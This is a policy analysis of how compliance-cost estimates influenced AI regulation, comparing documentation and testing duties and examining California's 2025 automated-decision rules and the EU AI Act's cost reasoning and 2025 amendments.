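The studies of pollution rules suggest that forecasts of total cost are less reliable than forecasts of cost per firm. That is a particular problem for the AI Act, because the largest disagreements about its cost concern how many systems are high-risk. The Commission's method also assumes that every firm complies. If many providers ignore the Act, or wrongly decide that their systems are exempt, spending will be below the forecast. People would probably cite the low figure as evidence that the Act was cheap, although, as with the coke ovens, spending would be low partly because firms had not provided the protection the Act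 requires.

Other factors should make the forecasts too high for firms that do comply. A firm that has built a test for bias in its CV-screening software can run the same test on the next version for much less. Specialist companies will probably sell tests and templates that many providers can share, and software may automate some of the paperwork. The Commission's 2021 estimate allowed for some fall in costs as firms gain experience, but the Commission could hardly have anticipated specific tools.

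Extra time may also lower costs. Harrington and colleagues noted that some rules probably turned out cheap because industry objections had delayed them, and firms used the delay to find better methods. The 2026 amendments gave providers of high-risk systems at least 16 more months. But the EPA underestimated the cost of its rule on car emissions tests even though the rule came into force long after its original deadline.

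The factors that could make forecasts for AI rules too low resemble those behind the section 404 underestimate. A provider of CV-screening software can measure how often the system shortlists men and women with equal qualifications, so part of its duty is as measurable as sulphur dioxide emissions. But until someone sets a standard, it can't know how large a difference is acceptable, how many test cases it needs or how much documentation an inspector will want. The European standards that should answer these questions are late. In the meantime, cautious firms will probably buy more legal advice and testing than they need, and others will do too little.

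The Commission's forecast for the AI Act left out quality management systems, much as the SEC's forecast left out the cost of having effective controls. Listed companies then found it expensive to prove to an auditor that their controls worked, even if the controls were not new. A software firm may likewise have sensible procedures that it has never had to write down or defend, and the AI Act will require it to do both.

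Whether forecasts turn out too high will probably depend on the duty. The cost of registering a product or filling in a standard form is easy to predict. With testing a system for discrimination, cheaper methods are more likely to emerge, but so are disputes about how much testing is enough.

Past forecasting errors don't give us a correction factor for the AI estimates. If the Commission's forecast of up to €7,000 per system were as far off as the most extreme forecasts among Simpson's 18 rules, the actual cost could be anywhere from about €600 to €34,000.

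Nobody can replace this range with a measurement until firms have had to comply. The first full year of compliance for CV-screening software will be 2028, and that year will include one-off start-up costs. A reliable figure for the normal yearly cost is therefore unlikely before 2030.

Even then, researchers will need to know what firms would have spent without the Act. According to *Retrospective analysis of US federal environmental regulation*, working out what would have happened without a rule is the most demanding part of any such study. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2023), in *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, recommended that regulators plan data collection when they adopt a rule. For the AI Act, someone would have to record soon how much testing and documentation firms already do. By December 2027, many will have changed their practices to prepare for the Act, making it much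 harder to tell what they would have done anyway.

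## Why might counting costs favour documents over tests?

Until firms have complied with an AI rule, legislators must rely on forecasts to decide which duties to keep. Officials can usually estimate what a duty costs firms, but not how much harm it prevents. Tests tend to cost a firm more than documents, so a legislator who wants a cheaper rule may cut the testing duties first. The rule would then mostly require documents, which may reveal little about whether a system is safe.

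Each step of this argument can fail, and official targets for reducing paperwork push in the opposite direction.

### Costs without benefits

Critics complained that officials count costs better than benefits long before there were AI rules. Heinzerling and Ackerman (2002), in *Pricing the Priceless*, called cost-benefit analysis a "deeply flawed method" for setting environmental standards. In *Was Environmental Protection Ever a Good Idea?* (2005), written with Rachel Massey, they described how analysts add up costs such as pollution-control equipment and compare them with a monetary value for the deaths and diseases a rule would prevent. They wrote that this effort "routinely fails".

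Benefits are probably even harder to value for AI rules. Epidemiologists can often estimate how many people a pollutant kills. But job applicants rarely find out why a CV screener wrongly rejected them, and no past record shows how often a frontier model will cause a catastrophe. The Commission did not put a monetary value on such effects for its 2025 amendments to the AI Act.

Leaving benefits out of an estimate biases a decision only if decision-makers treat them as zero. *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?* (Chen and Libgober, 2021) reports survey experiments on a nationally representative American sample. Having to weigh a policy's costs and benefits made people less inclined to support it just because their own party proposed it, while having to give reasons made almost no difference. The improvement seemed to come from attempting the analysis, whether or not people did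 it correctly. The participants were ordinary citizens with a much simpler task than an official's, but the result suggests that legislators should consider benefits even when they can't measure them well, which a cost figure alone doesn't prompt them to do.

### Do tests cost more?

In most of the AI estimates, tests cost more than documents. The gap is widest for frontier models, but testing was also the largest cost for the average high-risk system in Renda and colleagues' study.

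Estimates for the EU's rules on methane leaks show a similar pattern. EDF Europe's *Carbon Limits analysis* (2026) reports that Carbon Limits, a consultancy, expects three typical kinds of producer to pay $0.2 million to $1.3 million a year for measuring emissions, $0.1 million to $0.5 million for compiling inventories of them, and $0.03 million to $0.2 million for verification. EDF Europe, an environmental group, used the figures to argue that the burden is modest, since the total is at most about 0.6% of the value of production. Verification is the cheapest part, so where firms already have a standard way to measure something, legislators may save them little by dropping the independent check.

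The main exception is the quality management system, which consists largely of written procedures but could cost a firm that starts from nothing far more than the tests for a single CV screener. The most expensive duty may also be missing from the figure that legislators see. The Commission's headline cost per system did not include robustness and accuracy, so a legislator who read only that figure had no reason to single out the tests.

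### Why legislators choose disclosure

Disclosure rules may also be popular for reasons that don't depend on any estimate. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) studied laws that require lenders, doctors, sellers and others to give people standard information before a decision. They argued that disclosure appeals to lawmakers because it "looks cheap". The government spends almost nothing, and the cost appears to fall on the party that withheld the information. Firms rarely resist strongly, because they prefer disclosure to harsher rules. The US Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which requires lenders to state the terms of a loan, by 92 votes to none.

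This supports only part of the argument about AI rules. Ben-Shahar and Schneider found that lawmakers rarely asked what disclosure cost, so the problem there was too little attention to cost. The costs can be substantial. Johns Hopkins Hospital spent $114,528 setting up a programme to comply with a law on informing patients of their rights, and also had continuing costs. Much of the expense is the same for a small firm as for a large one. A proper count might have made disclosure look less attractive.

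Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argued that disclosure can prevent stronger rules from developing, because lawmakers think the problem is solved. That could happen with AI rules even if nobody cut a testing duty, since legislators might never propose one. But much of the evidence that disclosure fails concerns borrowers and patients who don't read or understand what they receive. A regulator reading a technical file has more time and expertise.

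Voters probably aren't the main source of pressure for cheaper AI rules. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between invented regulatory proposals, shown in pairs. Respondents chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preference was weaker among highly educated people, people with high incomes, and managers and professionals. The proposals included no cost figures, so the experiment doesn't show what people would give up for safety.

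The 2035 Initiative's *The public strongly supports methane regulations in Europe* reports an experiment by Parrish Bergquist and Paasha Mahdavi in which 80% to 90% of respondents supported European methane rules. Telling them about the costs hardly changed this. People may care less about costs that fall on oil and gas companies than about costs they expect to pay themselves. Still, if cost estimates weaken AI rules, they probably do so mainly through officials, legislators and the firms that lobby them.

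### What a document shows about safety

Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) offers a different explanation for rules that rely on plans and records. It argues that a regulator's best choice depends on how easily the regulator can measure the result it wants and how similar the firms are. If the regulator can measure the result, it can set a performance standard, such as a limit on emissions. If firms are alike and their technology is stable, it can require a particular technology. If results are hard to measure and firms differ, it has a strong reason to require each firm to analyse its own risks and plan how to control them. On this view, a regulator might choose documentation duties for AI even if testing cost firms nothing.

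Whether such a plan protects anyone depends on what happens after the firm has written it. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm that doesn't plan expects a penalty P₁. A firm that plans pays the cost of planning and then learns M, its gain or loss from carrying out the plan. If it shelves the plan, it expects a penalty P₂. The firm will therefore act on the plan only if

M > −P₂

Suppose the maker of a CV screener finds that the software ranks women too low. Retraining it would cost €20,000 and bring in €5,000 of extra sales, so M is −€15,000. The firm will retrain it only if it expects a penalty of more than €15,000 for not doing so. Under a rule that requires only a written risk assessment, that penalty, P₂, is zero, so the firm can describe the problem accurately and do nothing about it.

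Planning rules can work without a penalty for failing to carry out the plan if the plan saves money. Massachusetts requires large users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but not to carry out the plan. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. Buying fewer chemicals often saves a firm money, whereas correcting a biased CV screener may only add to its costs. Coglianese and Lazer thought that in most cases regulators would have to enforce both the planning and the action.

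The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) struggled to check compliance with its rules requiring fish processors to identify hazards, write control plans and keep records. Its inspectors visited once a year and looked at one product line. In about half of the visits that line wasn't running, so they could check only the paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most processors' plans still didn't comply. Firms also had little reason to list a hazard that inspectors were unlikely to notice. Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, concluded that such strategies can help but are not reliable enough to be the main means of environmental protection.

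AI documents can have the same weakness. According to *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026), most teams write risk registers, slides and reports that have no connection to the code that trains the model. The paper describes software that generates compliance evidence during training, which its developers tried on a credit-scoring model and a medical imaging system. If such tools work for many kinds of system, documents could include test results at little extra cost. Until then, complete documentation is weak evidence that a system is safe.

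### When the target covers only paperwork

The EU's targets for cutting administrative burden create the opposite incentive, because they cover only information duties. In Renda and colleagues' study, dropping the robustness and accuracy requirement would save an average provider €10,733, but little of that would count towards the 25% target because most of it is the cost of testing and improving the product. Dropping the documentation requirement would save only €4,390, but most of that would count, after a deduction for what the firm would have done anyway. An official who needs savings by 2029 therefore has more reason to cut the documentation requirement.

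The pressure to cut records may be at least as strong as the pressure to cut tests, because officials have to report their progress towards a published burden target. A total-cost estimate counts against an expensive test however much harm the test prevents, and cutting a useful record counts towards a burden target as much as cutting a useless one. Officials can also meet a burden target without losing information, for example by letting a firm file one report instead of two.

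The effect on tests depends on which costs the government measures. The British target covers all regulation, so cutting a testing duty could help to meet it. California's economic assessments cover product changes and tests as well as paperwork. Even in the EU, the burden target could apply to a self-assessment that officials class as reporting.

### An invented example

Suppose legislators are considering two duties for makers of CV-screening software. Documentation would cost a firm €8,000 and prevent €10,000 of expected harm (harm weighted by its probability). Testing would cost €25,000 and prevent €100,000. Assume for now that the two duties work independently and that none of the testing counts as administrative burden.

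| How officials decide | Duties kept | Cost | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap total cost at €10,000 | Documentation | €8,000 | €10,000 | €2,000 |
| Cut administrative burden by dropping documentation | Testing | €25,000 | €100,000 | €75,000 |
| Compare net benefits | Both | €33,000 | €110,000 | €77,000 |

A cap of €30,000 would leave enough money for either duty but not both. If officials simply dropped the more expensive duty, they would keep the documents and leave €22,000 of the allowance unused, even though a comparison of benefits would favour the tests.

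The burden target does much less damage here. A 25% cut would require saving only €2,000 on documentation. If the shorter documents prevented a quarter less harm, the public would lose €2,500 of protection and the net benefit would fall from €77,000 to €76,500.

These results assume that the duties work independently. Suppose instead that without records, inspectors can't tell which firms have run the tests, and many firms stop testing. Testing alone might then prevent only €40,000 of harm, for a net benefit of €15,000. Dropping the documents would save €8,000 and lose €70,000 of protection. The burden target would then do nearly as much harm as the cap.

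The argument against the cap also depends on the tests working. In the original example, testing is worthwhile if it prevents more than €25,000 of harm, a quarter of the assumed amount. If it prevented only €20,000, officials would be right to drop it.

### Other reasons to prefer documents

Regulators often need both documents and tests, though the example treats them as alternatives. The US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to write food-safety plans, and it also set limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. Tests alone were not enough, because laboratories could check only a few samples and plants sometimes had to ship meat before the results arrived. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a similar combination for AI of published information and independent verification, which it calls "trust-but-verify". Legislators who pass documentation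 duties first may be preparing to require tests, though they may never do so.

A regulator may also reasonably decide that the tests aren't good enough to require. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that AI varies too much for uniform performance tests and recommend rules that require firms to manage their own risks. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) compares AI tests with crash tests. If a car withstands a crash at 100 km/h, engineers can expect it to withstand a slower one, because they understand the physics. No comparable theory explains which factors determine an AI model's behaviour, so a model can pass a test and still fail in daily use.

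This objection is strongest for general-purpose models. Coglianese and Crum accept tests for narrow uses, such as requiring an AI-assisted braking system to pass the standard test for brakes. A CV screener is also narrow, and comparing how it treats identical CVs under men's and women's names measures behaviour that matters in its task, though it won't reveal every kind of bias. For frontier models, a test that finds a dangerous ability is still informative, even if a test that finds nothing doesn't prove the model is safe. Immature testing methods are therefore a better reason not to treat a pass as a guarantee than a reason not to test.

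Firms may also resist tests because they fear the results. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a firm has a 10% chance of discovering a change worth $1 million to itself, so its expected gain from looking is $100,000. If there is also a 10% chance that it discovers a change that helps only the public, and the regulator would force it to spend $2 million on that change, the expected gain becomes a loss of $100,000 and the firm would rather not look. They also note that regulators could use a firm's own environmental audits against it, and that governments responded by assuring firms that they generally wouldn't use audits this way.

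An AI developer could have the same worry about a test that reveals discrimination or a dangerous ability, and frontier developers also want to protect their secrets. A firm with these concerns might publicly object to the cost of tests, since that is easier to defend than not wanting to know the results. In that case, a lower cost estimate wouldn't end its opposition.

### What to check in the actual rules

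The changes lawmakers and regulators made to AI rules in the EU, California and other American states can help distinguish between these explanations. If they cut expensive tests and kept cheaper documents, cost framing is a plausible cause. Burden targets are more likely if they cut small paperwork duties and kept expensive tests. Cuts to cheap tests would suggest that immature methods, secrecy or liability mattered more.

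If decision-makers weighed benefits as well as costs, an expensive duty with large measured benefits should have been more likely to survive than a similar duty without them. This may be hard to check, because few AI duties have measured benefits. If nobody estimated the benefits of either the duties that were dropped or those that were kept, the outcome can't show whether an estimate would have saved a test.

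The official record may also show whether decision-makers cited cost when they made the change. This is stronger evidence if they referred to a particular estimate and the change removed that cost. It is weaker if they also mentioned legal authority or unfinished standards, because they might have made the same change for those reasons alone. And if a firm supplied the cost argument, it may really have been worried about what a test would find.

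## What did cost arguments change in California's rules on automated decisions?

In May 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) narrowed its draft rules on automated decisions and deleted a duty to test some systems for errors and discrimination. It estimated that the whole revised package would cost businesses 64% less in the first year. That figure doesn't show that the agency deleted the duty because of cost, since it never estimated what the tests would cost and its published savings came from other changes.

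In 2020, California voters approved a law that created the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) and directs it to write regulations on yearly cybersecurity audits, risk assessments, and people's rights to learn about automated decisions and opt out of them. The agency published its draft on 22 November 2024 and took comments for three months. On 4 April 2025, its five-member board told staff to cut the draft back, as Mondaq (2025) reported. The board voted 5–0 on 1 May to seek comments on a revised version, according to Privacy Daily's *Calif. Privacy Agency Provides 'More Time to Digest' Revised ADMT Draft* (2025), and adopted the regulations on 24 July.

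### The first estimate

In a report for the agency, *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) estimated the costs and benefits of the first draft. They counted 52,326 businesses subject to California's privacy law.

| Part of the draft | Firms | Cost per firm | First-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | 25,167 | $39,375–362,500 | $2.05 billion |
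| Automated decisions | 13,082–52,326 | $21,874–32,810 | $835 million |
| Updates to existing privacy rules | up to 52,326 | about $7,000 on average | $369 million |
| Risk assessments | 13,082–52,326 | $6,768 | $207 million |
| Total | | | $3.46 billion |

The economists based their audit estimates on hours and pay rates suggested by industry experts. A firm with revenue below $100 million would need 750 hours of its own staff's time at $75 an hour, or $56,250. A firm with revenue above $1 billion would pay an outside auditor $290 an hour for 1,250 hours. Firms that already used a recognised security framework would save 30%.

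The economists' estimate of 120 hours for a risk assessment is low because it covers only the work of organising and recording information. They wrote that a complete assessment usually takes months and several employees, but they assumed that laws against unfair business practices already require firms to weigh the harms of using personal data. They also included the cost of only the first assessment at each firm, although some firms would need several.

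The estimators relied mostly on their own judgement for the cost of the rules on automated decisions. They assumed that a programmer would work on compliance for four to six hours a day for 60 days, or 240 to 360 hours, at $91.14 an hour. The totals for automated decisions and risk assessments are averages of three scenarios, in which the duties apply to a quarter, half or all of the businesses.

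The programmer's hours had to cover notices, opt-outs, answers to people's requests and the testing of some systems. The economists noted that the existing privacy regulations did not address "testing the algorithms in the first place". They described testing and opt-outs as the more expensive duties but did not estimate the cost of either one separately.

### What the agency removed and kept

The CPPA explained each change in the CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. The table lists the main ones.

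| Duty in the 2024 draft | Final regulations |
|---|---|
| Evaluate systems that identify or profile people by physical or biological traits for error and discrimination, and adopt procedures and training to keep them working as intended | Deleted |
| Evaluate a hiring tool, and adopt safeguards, before refusing applicants an opt-out | Replaced: the tool must work for its purpose and not unlawfully discriminate |
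| Assess the risks of selling personal data, automating significant decisions and certain other uses | Kept, for fewer uses and with fewer items to record |
| Stop an activity if its risks to privacy outweigh its benefits | Replaced by a statement of the goal of a risk assessment |
| File a short version of each new or updated risk assessment | Replaced by the number of assessments, the kinds of data involved and an executive's declaration |
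| Notify people about automated decisions, let them opt out and explain outcomes on request | Kept, but only for significant decisions made without human involvement |
| Send a further notice after an adverse decision | Deleted |
| Have an independent cybersecurity audit every year | Kept, with shorter reports and a phase-in until April 2030 |

The deleted testing section would have applied, for example, to software that infers job applicants' emotions from their faces in a video interview. An employer using it would have had to evaluate the software or review the supplier's evaluation. The CPPA wrote that it removed the section "to simplify implementation for businesses at this time".

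That section did not cover CV screeners that only read text, but the first draft still gave employers a reason to test them. Under that draft, an employer could refuse to let applicants opt out if it had evaluated its screener and adopted safeguards. Under the final rules, it can refuse if the screener works and does not unlawfully discriminate. A careful employer will still test, because it cannot otherwise know whether it qualifies, but a careless one can claim the exception without testing and may be caught only if someone investigates.

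The agency also dropped the rule that a business must not go ahead when the risks outweigh the benefits. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, this change lowers the penalty for identifying a risk and doing nothing about it, although laws against discrimination and unfair practices still apply.

For automated decisions, the agency removed the prescribed tests and kept some notices, but it cut other notices, along with filings and items that firms had to record. It kept the largest testing duty, the cybersecurity audit, in which an auditor has to run tests and interview staff as well as read documents. These tests concern data security, though, and reveal little about whether software makes fair decisions.

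### Where the savings came from

The agency projected that the revisions would save about $2.25 billion in the first year, including 83% of the cost of the automated-decision rules, according to Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025). The official estimate of the package's ten-year cost fell by half.

| Part of the regulations | Ten-year cost, first draft | Ten-year cost, final |
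|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $6.2 billion | $3.44 billion |
| Automated decisions | $2.5 billion | $0.45 billion |
| Risk assessments | $0.62 billion | $0.62 billion |
| Updates to existing privacy rules | $0.37 billion | $0.33 billion |
| Total | $9.7 billion | $4.83 billion |

The agency published the two totals and the final breakdown. The first draft's breakdown follows from the economists' assumption that yearly costs would start at 30% of the first year's cost in the second year and fall gradually to 15%. This breakdown adds up to the agency's total.

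The 83% saving on automated decisions appears to come entirely from covering fewer firms. The economists' three scenarios average 30,524 firms. After the agency limited the rules to systems that replace human judgement, it expected them to cover 10% of businesses, or 5,233 firms, which is 83% fewer. At the original average of 300 hours per firm, the first-year cost falls from $835 million to $143 million, also 83%. The agency therefore seems to have counted no saving from deleting the testing section.

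The new number of firms is also a guess, based on the agency's "knowledge and expertise". If the rules covered a quarter of businesses, as in the economists' lowest scenario, the saving would be 57%.

The agency attributed one small saving to changes in provisions about testing. It estimated that risk assessments would take 10% fewer hours, partly because firms no longer had to record certain safeguards for accuracy and against discrimination. This saving of 12 hours, or $677 per firm, also includes several unrelated items. The agency also expected slightly fewer firms to need an assessment. Together, these changes should have lowered the cost by about 12%, but the ten-year estimate hardly changed, so the agency probably changed another assumption too.

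Most of the remaining savings came from audits, and much of that came from a change in how the agency counted business-as-usual costs. The agency decided that existing law already required every business to use a security framework, so it applied the 30% discount to all of them instead of only the 10% to 50% that the economists believed were using one. This lowered the ten-year estimate by $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion, depending on whether one counts it before or after the cut in audit hours. It did not change any firm's duties or what a firm without a framework will spend.

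The phase-in also made the first year look cheaper. Without it, the first-year saving would have been about $1.7 billion instead of $2.25 billion, so roughly a quarter of the saving was postponed spending.

These figures count against the idea that officials removed the tests because an estimate showed they were expensive. Audits made up 59% of the first-year cost, and CPPA (2024) had already put them at $2.06 billion in preliminary estimates that July, so officials who only wanted a lower total would have started with the audits. Officials also removed the ban on activities whose risks outweigh their benefits, even though its official cost was zero because the economists assumed that other laws already prohibited those activities.

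Cost still mattered in a looser sense. The agency said dozens of changes, including the removal of mandatory evaluations, were needed to "simplify implementation". Officials can want to lighten a requirement without knowing what it costs. A separate cost estimate for testing might have helped the case for that section, if it had turned out to be small compared with the cost of the audits.

### Why the audits survived

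The economists put a dollar value on only one benefit, a reduction in cybercrime, which they attributed to audits and risk assessments together. They found no data for valuing the rules on automated decisions, and they described the reduction in hiring discrimination without estimating its value. The agency kept most of the scope of the audit and risk assessment duties but cut the number of firms covered by the automated-decision rules by 83%. This is what one would expect if agencies are less likely to cut duties whose benefits have been measured.

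The estimate itself is very weak. The economists started with the losses that Californians report to the FBI from seven kinds of cybercrime, and projected them to grow from $2.4 billion in 2027 to $105.2 billion in 2036. They assumed that victims report only 20% of losses, a rate taken from the victims of one ransomware gang. They then assumed that the rules would prevent 12.6% of losses, because an IBM survey had found that data breaches cost that much more than average at organisations that badly neglected security rules. For 2027 this gives

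$2.4 billion ÷ 0.20 × 12.6% = $1.5 billion

and for 2036 it gives $66.3 billion. The California Department of Finance (2024) repeated the resulting average, $18.6 billion a year, in its comments on the assessment.

The projected growth is hard to believe. Californians reported losses of nearly $2.2 billion from all cybercrime in 2023, and the forecast for seven kinds of crime in 2036 is 48 times as high. Much of the increase comes from how the economists calculated growth. They divided the total growth over a period by the number of years, and then apparently compounded the result. If losses rose fivefold in eight years, this method would give a growth rate of 50% a year, which would multiply losses by about 26 over the next eight years.

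When the agency revised the rules, it shortened the audits and delayed many of them, but its estimate of the ten-year benefit rose from $186 billion to $282 billion. The ten-year period had moved from 2027–2036 to 2028–2037. Dropping 2027, with $1.5 billion in benefits, and adding 2037, with $111 billion, raised the total by about $110 billion, more than the whole increase. Because the estimate rose even though the rules got weaker, it is a poor guide to how strict they should be.

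In a similar oddity, the CPPA's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* lists a "less stringent" alternative at $7.8 billion, more than the $4.8 billion for the final rules. The agency had designed that alternative to be milder than the first draft, and apparently did not update the alternative's estimated cost when it recalculated the baseline for the final rules.

A simpler explanation for the audits' survival is that the law requires them every year, so the agency could shorten or delay them but could not drop them. The law also directs the agency to require risk assessments and to regulate access to automated decisions and opt-outs from them, and these rules also survived in some form. For the separate testing section, the agency probably had to rely more on its general power to further the law's purposes.

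### Pressure on the agency

The California Chamber of Commerce challenged both the cost estimates and the agency's legal authority. CMC (2024), the Chamber's consultants, objected that the official costs covered only wages and contractors and ignored how businesses and consumers would react to the rules. The CalChamber Alert's *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024) summarised CMC's finding that the agency had understated costs and overstated savings, and predicted fewer jobs and lower tax revenue.

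The criticism was justified for the savings but only partly for the costs, because Behnke and colleagues had separately modelled the effects on the wider economy. They forecast 98,000 fewer jobs and $50 billion less output in the first year, which gave opponents much more alarming numbers than the direct cost. These forecasts also depended little on what the rules required. After the revision cut the first-year cost by 64%, the agency lowered its forecast of lost jobs by only 6%, to 92,000.

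CalChamber (2025) also argued that the draft exceeded the CPPA's powers and intruded on work by the legislature and the governor. In *FSOR Appendix B*, its replies to comments on the revised draft, the agency maintained that the final rules were within its authority. But a duty that the law does not name is easier to challenge in court, however much compliance costs.

Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the agency that he was "pleased to learn" of the board's decision in April to narrow the rules. His letter came after that decision and so cannot have caused it, though it may have discouraged the board from changing course in May. He may also have made his views known earlier.

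The revision also addressed possible constitutional defects in the risk assessments, according to the National Law Review (2025). The likely problem was free speech, since requiring a business to write and submit opinions about the harm it does may be compelled speech. This would explain why the agency stopped asking for short versions of the assessments, though the agency said it wanted to reduce the time businesses spent preparing them. Neither reason explains why the agency deleted the testing section, which required a business to evaluate its software but not to publish the result.

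California's one-year limit on rulemaking made it easier to cut duties than to redraft them, but it was probably not the main reason for the cuts, because the board adopted the rules four months before the year was up. An agency that misses the limit must start again. According to the CPPA's *Potential Modifications to Proposed Regulations* (2025), major changes need a new 45-day comment period, while substantial changes closely related to the original text need only 15 days. Deleting a duty is more likely to qualify for the shorter period than replacing it with a new kind of test.

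The surviving record does not allow a precise ranking of these causes. The best explanation is probably that the agency wanted a lighter, legally safer package and dropped the tests because the law did not clearly require them. The cost estimate added to the pressure for a lighter package but did not single out the tests.

### Who the rules still protect

Board chair Jennifer Urban described the rules on automated decisions as "cut to the bone", according to Privacy World. At the May meeting, executive director Tom Kemp said the agency would try to balance strong privacy protection with innovation. Board member Drew Liebert said that relying on consumers to protect their own data "never has worked, and is totally unreasonable", according to the CPPA's *Reporter's Transcript of Proceedings* (2025). Yet the rules on automated decisions that the board unanimously advanced that day depend largely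 on individuals reading a notice, asking questions and opting out.

Consumer groups objected most to the narrower definition. The first draft covered software that substantially helped people make decisions, and the final rules cover only software that replaces human decision-making. EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, argued that the change ignores research showing that people rely too much on automated systems. Other critics warned that employers would avoid the rules by adding a token human reviewer, as they said employers had done under New York City's law on automated hiring tools.

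The agency replied that a token reviewer would not be enough. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This standard is demanding if an inspector checks it, but applicants cannot see how long a recruiter spent on their CV, and the rules do not require employers to measure how often recruiters overrule the software. Some businesses complained that even the narrower definition could cover routine tools, while others welcomed it.

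The rules on automated decisions do not apply to CV-screening software when a recruiter properly reviews every application, even if the software ranks women too low and the recruiter usually follows its ranking. If the software rejects half of the applicants before anyone reads their CVs, those applicants are probably entitled to a notice and an explanation. The employer can still refuse to let them opt out if the software works and does not unlawfully discriminate, and the regulations no longer explicitly require the employer to evaluate the software first.

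## What did cost arguments change in the EU AI Act?

Cost arguments shaped the AI Act twice. When the European Commission designed the Act in 2021, it gave cost as one reason for letting most makers of high-risk systems check their own compliance. In November 2025 it proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, that it expected to save €297 million to €433 million a year. Parliament and the Council postponed the high-risk requirements in 2026. The testing requirements stayed in the Act, but makers of CV-screening software must meet them 16 months later than planned, and no outside body has to check that they do.

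### The options in 2021

In its impact assessment, the European Commission compared five ways of regulating AI.

| Option | Commission's view of the cost |
|---|---|
| Voluntary label for trustworthy AI | No net cost, since firms join only if it pays |
| Separate laws for particular problems | Low in total, sometimes high for each system |
| Binding requirements for high-risk AI | Moderate for each system, low in total |
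| The same, plus voluntary codes for other AI (chosen) | As above |
| Binding requirements for all AI | By far the highest |

The Commission expected the last option to protect people best, because makers would have had to test every AI system before selling it. It rejected the option because the cost would grow with the number of systems, and most of the added systems posed little risk. That was a reasonable use of a cost estimate, since testing software that schedules lecture rooms, for example, would cost money and prevent little harm. Small and medium-sized firms also favoured limiting the requirements to high-risk AI, by 51% to 21%.

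### Why most makers check themselves

The Commission also considered weaker duties for systems like CV screeners, but rejected them. Under this option, only AI that threatened people's safety would have needed a conformity assessment. Makers of systems that threatened fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination, would have had to supply documentation and information, and the firms using those systems would have managed the risks.

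The European Commission acknowledged that assessment by independent bodies "would be more effective" than internal checks at protecting fundamental rights. But it proposed outside assessment only for AI safety components in products and for remote biometric identification in public places, such as cameras that recognise faces in a crowd. Makers of other listed systems could assess themselves. The Commission wrote that restricting outside checks "further limits the expenditure to the most relevant cases only".

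How much self-assessment saved depends on what an outside assessor would have done. Renda and colleagues had estimated that examining every high-risk system in 2025, including some testing, would cost €727 million. Their forecast implied about 39,000 such systems. At the Commission's lower fee of €3,000 to €7,500 for reviewing a product's documentation, checking them all would have cost €117 million to €293 million. The Commission allowed about €100 million for the checks it kept, so self-assessment may have saved from under €20 million to more than €600 million a year.

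Besides cost, legislators had another reason to limit outside checks, at least at first, for systems not covered by product safety rules. They point out in the Act's preamble that professional certifiers have most of their experience in product safety. That concern is consistent with experts' comments to Renda's team that assessors seldom or never test medical software. An outside check of a CV screener might have been little more than a second reading of the maker's documents.

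The Commission also planned other safeguards for self-assessed systems. Market surveillance authorities would be able to inspect a system and demand its source code and data. Makers would have to list their systems in a public database, so that authorities and customers could see what was on sale. Officials assumed in April 2021 that many harmonised standards would be ready within three to four years, before the requirements applied. The Commission expected self-assessment to be cheap partly because makers could use the tests in those standards instead of working out their own.

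### What the Scrutiny Board objected to

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, rejected the first draft of the Act's assessment in December 2020. Its objections appear in the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021). The Board found that the draft did not show how large the costs were for the systems the Act would cover, or whether fixed costs would keep small firms out of the market. It also found the set of options incomplete and asked for reasons for the choice of high-risk uses and obligations.

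The Board approved a revised version in March 2021, a month before publication, but wrote that the Commission still had not justified its cost figures or given their sources. It asked the Commission to explain in detail where and why the figures differed from those in the supporting study. The Commission's estimate per system was less than a quarter of the study's €29,277.

A table attached to the second opinion gives the Commission's estimates of costs per system in euros, but lists the benefit of fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights as "Not quantifiable". The Board did not ask the Commission in either opinion to estimate how much harm the Act would prevent. It did ask the Commission to explain what success would look like, and the Commission responded with indicators such as the number of serious incidents.

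Officials kept all five requirements in the proposal, although such a table could easily have encouraged them to drop the more expensive ones. The five included robustness and accuracy, which the table's compliance figure left out.

### The savings table of 2025

By late 2025 the standards were overdue, and many member states had not appointed the authorities that would enforce the Act. The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, along with several smaller changes. It justified the lack of an impact assessment by writing in the proposal that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared".

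Firms had suggested several alternatives. In the consultation responses summarised by the European Commission, some wanted a year without penalties while they complied voluntarily, others wanted to wait 6 to 24 months for standards to be published, and others wanted different dates for different industries. These alternatives would have differed in their cost to firms and in how long they delayed protection, so officials could have compared them.

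Instead, Commission staff estimated the savings from the package they had chosen.

| Change | Calculation | Saving per year | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| End firms' duty to ensure AI literacy | 222,750 firms × €1,000 | €222.75 million | 51–75% |
| Delay the high-risk requirements | 34% × (€100–500 million + €100 million) | €68–204 million | 23–47% |
| Move some supervision to the EU's AI Office | 62 fewer posts × €60,000 | €3.7 million | about 1% |
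| Lighter documentation for mid-sized firms | 1,250 firms × 25% × €8,000 | €2.5 million | under 1% |
| End registration of exempted systems | 1,485 firms × €100 | €0.15 million | under 0.1% |
| Total | | €297–433 million | |

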